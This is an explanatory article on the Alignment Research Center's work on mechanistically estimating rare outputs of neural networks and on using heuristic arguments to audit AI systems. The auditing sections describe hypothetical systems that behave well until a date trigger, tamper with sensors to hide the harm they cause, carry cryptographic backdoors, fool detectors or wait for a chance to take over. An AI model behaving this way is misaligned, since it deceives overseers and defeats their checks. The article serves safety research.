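The table leaves out constant factors and holds the number of layers fixed. The guaranteed advantage is smaller than the best rows suggest, because getting an error slightly below 1/n³ requires fourth cumulants. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version matches sampling for any squared error ε² that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The factorized version beats sampling by a factor of n if ε² is at most about 1/n².

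The proof covers only networks with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend it. The accuracy is an average over random weights, so the theorem does not guarantee accuracy for any particular network. It also describes what happens as the width n grows, and does not establish whether a width of 256 is large enough.

### What the experiments found

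Wu and colleagues ran the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They used averages over about 17 billion samples per network as the true values, and measured computation in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

The method is exact with one hidden layer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100, and sometimes higher. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth cumulants did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard refinement of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for two other activation functions were similar.

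The main weakness of cumulant propagation is depth. Its measured error grew roughly like Lᴷ in deep networks, where L is the number of layers, while sampling's error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where n is the network's width. When K = 3, going from two layers to eight would then multiply the squared error by up to 64. Narrow networks are also a problem, because tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse when n is small. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth increases without limit, or on networks of fixed width as the required precision increases.

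The algorithms also generally did worse in running time on a graphics processor than their operation counts suggest. They still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often lose to it. This is partly because the operation counts exclude redundant work that the current program does and a better one would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of this gap.

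The results for rare events are more impressive. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the sum exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they compared the third-cumulant version of the algorithm with 5,695 random samples, which took about as much computation. Once the probability falls below 1/5,695, sampling has a larger typical error than guessing 0. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. It remained the best method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Beyond that point, no method was much better than guessing 0.

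The second-best method was a hybrid that estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant of the final sum from samples and used cumulant propagation only for the last step. A method that ignored the third cumulant did worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how the final sum departs from a Gaussian, and cumulant propagation calculated this departure more accurately than sampling could.

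The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened a public contest for better estimates of random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Entrants receive a network's weights and a fixed amount of computation, and must predict the average activation of every hidden neuron. They may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both, according to *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* by AIcrowd, which hosts the contest. AIcrowd acknowledges that existing methods break down as networks get deeper. No official results had appeared by early October 2026.

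### Expectations of random products

Cumulant propagation suits networks because their layers mix many values. The Alignment Research Center has a second family of methods for problems whose output is a product of many simple random factors. One such problem is to find the probability that a random vector lies on the positive side of k random planes through the origin. Each factor is 1 if the vector is on the positive side of one plane and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the vector is on the positive side of all k planes.

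The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of some low degree, which stops the calculation from growing exponentially. With degree 0, it keeps only the average. Each plane then contributes a factor of ½, so the estimate is 1/2ᵏ, the same as the presumption of independence gives.

With degree 1, the algorithm also tracks the direction in which the surviving vectors tend to point. If two planes have positive directions 60° apart, the true probability that a vector lies on the positive side of both is 1/3, because a vector on the positive side of one is more likely to be on the positive side of the other. Degree 0 gives 0.25, and degree 1 gives 0.25 + (cos 60°)/(2π), or about 0.330. Larger budgets allow higher degrees. In n dimensions, the algorithm uses the largest degree d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the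 number of samples used by the random sampling it is compared with.

For other problems, the Center keeps the features of the partial product that are most likely to matter once the remaining factors are multiplied in. It can identify them because it knows the distribution of those factors. The same approach applies to estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause in a random logical formula made of three-part clauses.

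The Center reports that these methods match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on planes and on random formulas. They are further behind on permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. If the entries are +1 or −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial, because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated and have expected value 0, as in the estimate for the Liouville function. This makes 0 a very good guess for their average. For a 10 × 10 matrix, the average of the 3.6 million terms is typically within about 0.0005 of 0, while a sample of 1,000 terms has a typical error of 0.03.

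These results have weaker support than those for networks. The Center has published them as internal notes and says a full paper may take some time. They also cover only random instances with a lot of symmetry. In its earlier post, the Center had no general solution for planes drawn from a lopsided distribution or for planes chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Rare outputs of language models

In their 2025 paper *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimates of rare events on small transformers with one to four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind current chatbots. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* defines the task as estimating the probability of a precisely described event, given a model and a distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

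One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, twenty fair coins all land heads about once in a million tries. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, all twenty land heads in about 12% of tries. Counting each success as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.000008, and averaging over all tries gives an accurate estimate of the original probability with far fewer tries. For a language model, it is hard to find a distribution of inputs that produces the rare output often enough.

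The other group uses activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs, records some of its internal values, fits a probability distribution to them and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. If an internal value looks Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the event occurs when it exceeds 5, the estimate is about 3 in 10 million, even if no sample came close to 5.

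According to the summary of Hilton's talk, also titled *Low probability estimation*, the best importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than plain sampling. Using a model's internals therefore helped, but on these models it helped less than choosing inputs more cleverly.

This does not strictly test the matching sampling principle, because activation extrapolation assumes that internal values on unseen inputs follow the pattern of those on seen inputs, which the Center's working rule for mechanistic methods forbids. But the ranking does show that plain sampling is not the only competitor that matters in practice. In theory, the principle covers the others too. An importance sampler can be treated as a new computation whose random input is the sampler's coin flips and whose output is its estimate. Matching plain sampling on this new computation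 means matching the importance sampler on the original one. Wu and colleagues therefore conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, given information about how training or selection produced the parameters. The conjecture implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games, but no experiment has come close to testing that.

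Hilton still considers methods that use a model's internals more promising in the long run. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the behaviour, whereas analysing the weights might reveal the mechanism without such inputs. His team has since moved to studying random networks, which are simpler.

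### From random to trained networks

Training can undo the features that make random networks easy to estimate. In a random network of width 256, each weighted sum combines hundreds of values with weights of around 0.09, so no single value dominates and the sum is nearly Gaussian. Training could give one neuron a large weight on a single earlier value. If that value is 0 half the time, the sum would be far from Gaussian. Training can also make a high-order cumulant large, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss it.

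In one training experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16. They estimated the student's average error by covariance propagation, rather than measuring it on sample inputs, and adjusted the weights to reduce that estimate. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. They suggest this is because their accuracy guarantee does not cover partly trained networks, and because errors from a neglected cumulant can push the same way at each training step, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

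The Center has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work here, because for some second layers the low-order cumulants are not the largest. The proposed advice instead lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The average output then depends on an infinite sum built from these coefficients. The Center believes it can collect the coefficients during training, but when it described the work, it had only partly solved how to compute the sum efficiently.

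There is no algorithm yet for deeper trained networks, only ideas about what the advice might contain. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, so that methods for random networks could apply again. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers, giving only his own views, admits that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be turned into advice. He adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

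There is also reason to doubt that anyone could extract good advice from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network in this way, no feasible analysis of the weights would help. The Center proposes to record structure while training creates it, before anything can hide it. The "train and explain" version of the principle is therefore the relevant one for trained networks, and it has the least evidence of any version.

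### From known distributions to real data

All the theorems and most of the experiments also assume that the exact distribution of inputs is known. In the random networks, every input is a standard Gaussian, and the first step of the algorithm uses this. Nobody can write down the distribution of questions people will ask a chatbot, since we have only examples of them.

One way around this is to use a second network to turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and to treat the two networks as one computation with a known input distribution. But the second network is also trained, so the estimator would need advice about it too.

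In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the same researcher proposes assuming a general form for the distribution, fitting it to the examples and then calculating the average output mechanistically. He accepts that the fitting relies on samples, since no deduction can establish how often people ask for help with homework. He argues that this is acceptable because nothing has optimized the data to look good to people, whereas training has optimized the model to do so.

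Using structure can greatly reduce error in simple cases. Suppose an input x is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 0, and we want the probability that x exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. Counting how many of T examples exceed 3 gives a squared error of about 0.00135/T. Estimating the mean from the same examples, then calculating the probability from the fitted Gaussian, gives about 0.00002/T, nearly seventy times less.

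The advantage depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. A two-sided exponential distribution with the same mean and variance as the Gaussian exceeds 3 about five times as often. If the inputs came from it, counting would approach the right answer as examples accumulated, but the fitted Gaussian would settle on about a fifth of the true probability.

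## What could an auditor of an AI system conclude from a heuristic argument?

An auditor may have to judge how likely an AI system is to do something disastrous without ever having seen it do so. If the system answers a billion requests a day, even a failure rate of one in a billion would mean about one failure a day. The auditor can look for evidence about such small rates through testing, proof or heuristic argument.

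### Testing for a one-in-a-billion failure

Suppose the auditor tests n randomly chosen requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So n clean tests support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. Lowering that bound to one in a billion requires about three billion clean tests, which would take 95 years at one test a second, or five weeks on a thousand machines. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a billion.

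Now suppose the auditor studies the system's internals and finds that a failure requires three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses this example. If the conditions are independent, as the previous section assumed, the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Other relations between them give very different rates.

| Relation between the conditions | Failure rate | At a billion requests a day |
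|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10⁻¹⁸ | One failure in 2.7 million years |
| Two share a cause | 10⁻¹⁴ | One in 270 years |
| Two always coincide | 10⁻¹² | One in 2.7 years |
| All three always coincide | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 a day |

In the second row, two of the conditions occur only in the one request in 10,000 that contains a rare file format. Among those requests, each condition holds 1% of the time, independently of the other. Each still has an overall probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, but both hold together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times what it would be if they were independent across all requests.

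An auditor who knows only the three individual probabilities can prove only that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶. Any lower figure depends on how the conditions are related.

### What to check before relying on the figure

The auditor should first check that a failure requires all three conditions. If the system could also fail in some other way with probability 10⁻¹⁰, that failure would be a hundred million times more likely than the one in the calculation. The individual probabilities must also be right for the requests the system will actually receive. Errors in measuring them matter less. If each were too low by a factor of two, the product would be too low by a factor of eight, whereas the shared file format changes it by a factor of 10,000.

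Tests can reveal some relations between conditions. In 100 million runs, two conditions that always coincide would appear together about 100 times, and the auditor would notice. In the file-format example, the two conditions would appear together about once on average, with a 37% chance of never appearing together.

It takes less work to construct requests that meet the first condition and count how many also meet the second. If none of 300 such requests does, the second condition probably holds in less than 1% of these cases, which puts the failure rate below 10⁻⁸. This assumes that the constructed requests resemble the natural ones that meet the first condition. The auditor can't test the third condition in the same way because they have never seen a case in which the first two both hold. Lowering the estimate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁸ therefore depends on presuming independence.

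The auditor might also be wrong about the whole argument. If they see a one-in-a-thousand chance that some unnoticed relation makes all three conditions coincide, their expected failure rate is at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, however small the calculated product is. This is the distinction between chance and defeasibility again. Here the product is 10⁻¹⁸, so the auditor's estimate should depend almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand probability, which the calculation doesn't provide. That probability should be higher if the developer, who wants a low estimate, chose which arguments to submit.

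### When the system behaves differently under test

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC discusses a system that checks the date every day. It behaves well until day 50, when it starts trying to kill everyone. Its developers train and test it only up to day 40, then use it until day 60.

| Evidence | What it supports | What happens with this system |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The failure rate is below about 3/n on requests like those tested | Every test up to day 40 is clean |
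| Proof | The specified failure cannot happen on any input that the proof covers | No valid proof can cover day 50, but one can cover days 1 to 40 |
| Heuristic argument | A best estimate, until someone finds an overlooked relation | The estimate can include the attack if it takes account of the date check and the inputs include day 50 |

The heuristic argument has an advantage here because it does not need an example of the attack, though it still requires an accurate description of the inputs. If the auditor describes only the first 40 days, the argument correctly gives an estimate near zero, and the auditor learns nothing about day 50.

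A proof would be better, but an auditor will usually fail to find one even for a safe system. A network with 300 ReLU neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to check separately. Calculating the range of possible values for each neuron is faster, but this has to allow for the worst combination. Suppose a network adds 100 values that are each −1 or 1, and fails if the sum reaches 60. The ranges alone prove only that the sum is at most 100, which does not rule out failure. If the values are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, the sum reaches 60 about once in two billion cases. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, and describes its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

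A proof also needs a formal definition of failure, and nobody has one for "disastrous". Tests and heuristic arguments need some definition too. Xu imagines a system that kills everyone but tampers with every camera and heart monitor so that they keep showing healthy people. If the auditor defines failure by what these sensors show, the system could pass all three.

### ARC's plan

ARC does not expect people to read its explanations of networks, which a program would use to calculate an estimate. In its 2026 account of the plan, the Alignment Research Center describes four steps:

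1. Watch the network during training and detect structure as training adds it.
2. Turn this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs, to estimate how often the network will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

To make "catastrophe" precise, developers would build a detector that returns 1 if an output of the network is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector could consist of many copies of a weaker model that investigate the output at length. The network followed by the detector forms a single large computation, and its average output is the catastrophe rate. During training, one process would look for inputs that raise this average while another adjusted the network to lower it.

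Sampling is too slow for training a network to avoid very rare catastrophes. If the catastrophe rate is one in a billion and each training step uses 10,000 samples, only about one step in 100,000 will include a catastrophe. The other steps give no information about how to reduce the rate. An estimate based on the network's structure could show which changes would help even if nobody had ever seen a catastrophe. ARC hopes that finding the advice such an estimate relies on will take about as much compute as training the network, which would roughly double the total.

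An estimator could match the accuracy of sampling and still give an auditor no information. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero for a very rare event requires no work and gives a tiny squared error. If the true rate is 10⁻¹², the squared error of this guess is 10⁻²⁴, while a million samples give an average squared error of 10⁻¹⁸.

Training a network against an estimate can also exploit the estimator's mistakes. A change to the network can lower the estimate either by making catastrophes rarer or by introducing a relation that the estimator overlooks, and training does not favor the first over the second. The problem resembles cherry-picking, except that training selects the network instead of the arguments. ARC therefore says that the estimator has to be adversarially robust, meaning that it stays accurate even when something is searching for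 its mistakes. None of the results on random networks test this robustness.

The detector has the same weakness, because a more capable network could learn to fool it. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. In ARC's 2026 account, a researcher writing only for himself calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Why finished weights may not be enough

ARC wants to watch training because scrambling a finished program could hide how it works. Cryptographers call this technique indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart.

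Suppose a function G turns a 128-bit password into a 256-bit string that looks random. A developer could defeat an auditor by storing a string h in a program and adding a hidden rule that makes the program do something disastrous whenever a user enters a password x for which G(x) = h.

If the developer chooses h at random, almost certainly no password works, because G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The rule then never applies, so the program computes the same function as a harmless program without the rule. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell the two apart.

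The developer could instead choose a secret password s and set h = G(s), so that the program has a working trigger. If G is secure, nobody can efficiently tell this h from a random string, so an auditor can't efficiently tell the obfuscated program with a trigger from the harmless one. Random tests don't help, since each has only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of finding the password.

A correct estimate of the failure rate would not reveal the danger either. The rate on random requests is about 2⁻¹²⁸, but the developer, who knows the password, can cause the disaster at any time. An average failure rate is useful only if the auditor's description of the inputs includes requests from people who know the password.

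Someone who had watched the developer write the program would have seen the secret, and ARC hopes that watching training will have the same benefit. One of its researchers gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network, but only by repeating the training. He suggests useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He admits ARC does not fully understand how this relates to watching training.

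This approach would require an auditor to observe a network's training from the start. A theorist who worked at ARC until January 2025 thinks the plan could fail if a company only adapted an older network whose original training ARC had not observed. He thinks ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new network from scratch.

The argument from obfuscation shows that analyzing finished weights can fail, but not that it will fail for ordinary networks. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes new work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of them. With modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

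Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. ARC's researcher similarly argues that no single neuron can deceive anyone, and that checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact. He therefore wants to divide a network's behaviour into simple parts that are independent of one another. An auditor would then need a reason to believe the parts are independent, as with the three conditions.

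### Detecting a change of mechanism

ARC has also considered mechanistic anomaly detection, which would not require anyone to define a catastrophe. A factory can find faulty products by rejecting those whose measurements are far from average, and this method would look for similar anomalies in the reasons for a system's behaviour. Developers would start with a heuristic explanation of why the system behaved well in a set of cases, then check whether the same explanation covered each new case.

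An explanation of why the system that attacks on day 50 behaved well before then has to include the fact that its date check always passed. On day 50 the check fails, so the developers could stop the system before knowing what it was about to do.

The difficulty is that harmless things also change. Xu points out in the interview with Filan that a system trained entirely before 2024 would encounter something new when 2024 began. He distinguishes between cases that come from the same distribution as the training data and cases that do not. For the first type, he thinks developers could flag everything new. With a million clean cases, he expects a false alarm rate of roughly one in a million.

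Xu's figure is about right for a single type of novelty, but a system may encounter many. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless features that each appear in one case in a million. Each has a 37% chance of being absent from the million clean cases. About 0.37% of later cases will then contain a feature the developers have never seen, which is 3,700 times Xu's figure. Xu suggests collecting more data and retraining. He also hopes to define mechanisms broadly enough that a system that learned to add small numbers would not trigger an alarm when it added larger ones by the same method.

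Filan replies that a broad definition could also let bad behaviour through. A system that commands an army may face its first coup and have to think about problems it has never considered. Treating this as the same mechanism requires describing the system's reasoning very generally. But under such a general description, a system that is always waiting for a chance to take over is also using the same mechanism on the day it acts. Xu accepts the objection as valid and close to the central problem.

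If the method worked, it could detect both deception and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its developers did not intend. But in ARC's 2026 account, an ARC researcher admits that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He says he cannot begin to explain how it would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

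### Facts that come from the world

The former ARC theorist worries most about what he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two names appeared together in its training data. An election and its causes could explain why they appeared together, but that explanation isn't inside the network, so an estimator would have to accept the pairing as a fact about the data.

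The estimator could accept too many claims as facts about the data. If it accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, its estimate explains nothing about safety. The theorist sees no clear way to separate such claims from genuine facts about the data.

He also worries that a program searching for the best explanation could waste effort. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The program might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that matter for deception. When a network uses search engines or interacts with people, a full explanation of its success would also have to include facts about the internet and human nature.

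In 2026 Paul Christiano, who had returned to ARC as its executive director, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to leave facts unexplained only when they concern data from an unknown source. For example, one should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing the games.

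For facts about data, he proposes choosing the simplest set from which one can derive the network's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is a very simple fact, but "this network always behaves well" is about as complicated as the network itself, because stating it requires specifying the network. The estimator should therefore look for simpler facts that explain the good behaviour.

He also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which details deserve an explanation. The advice π would describe the network's overall structure and could be roughly as large as the network. The estimator Ẽ would handle unimportant details by using more computation. This proposal is clearer than the one the theorist criticized, but it remains untested. Christiano says ARC could test its treatment of data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

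### Combining statistics with logic

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left convinced that its project was based on a confusion. He writes in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that he thought statistical and logical arguments were entirely separate, although some examples, such as the one about twin primes, involved both. He compares this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists even though there need not be a single theory combining the two subjects.

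He changed his mind after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about why a circuit might have a surprising property. To adapt his examples to an audit, suppose a program fails if it finds a counterexample to a proven theorem, or if a 100-bit hash of its input is all zeros. The proof rules out the first failure. Nobody has a proof about the second, but presuming that the bits are independent gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An auditor needs both arguments to estimate the failure rate.

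Vaintrob still objects that the independence of two particular parts of a circuit is an ordinary mathematical claim, which someone has to prove for that circuit. He also doubts that heuristic arguments will help against deception that relies on cryptography, such as secret messages hidden in a model's outputs. He would prefer less work on general questions of logic and more experiments on particular systems. For instance, he notes that ARC had not proposed which independence assumptions to make for a network that recognizes the texture of a cat's fur.

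Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, thinks the best case for the work does not depend on the full plan. He expects that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would be useful for something if researchers could convincingly apply it to neural networks, just as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. The former theorist replied that even this would require solving the problem of learned facts. Hilton later largely agreed, because any realistic system that is hard to make safe will have learned from real data. He and his colleagues found only one exception, estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe would occur on formally defined inputs, and they did not find it especially compelling.

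### The developers' odds and current practice

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained networks, handling real data and answering questions that cannot be answered by sampling. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, a form of the no-coincidence principle, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them, to which he gives less than even odds.

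He thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The former theorist puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at about 0%.

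No auditor of AI systems appears to rely on a formal heuristic argument yet, and no estimator exists for the large trained networks they have to assess. Christiano says he can find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematical problem only by running it and counting. METR, which evaluates AI systems, began as a separate group within ARC, but its evaluations had no connection with ARC's theoretical work.
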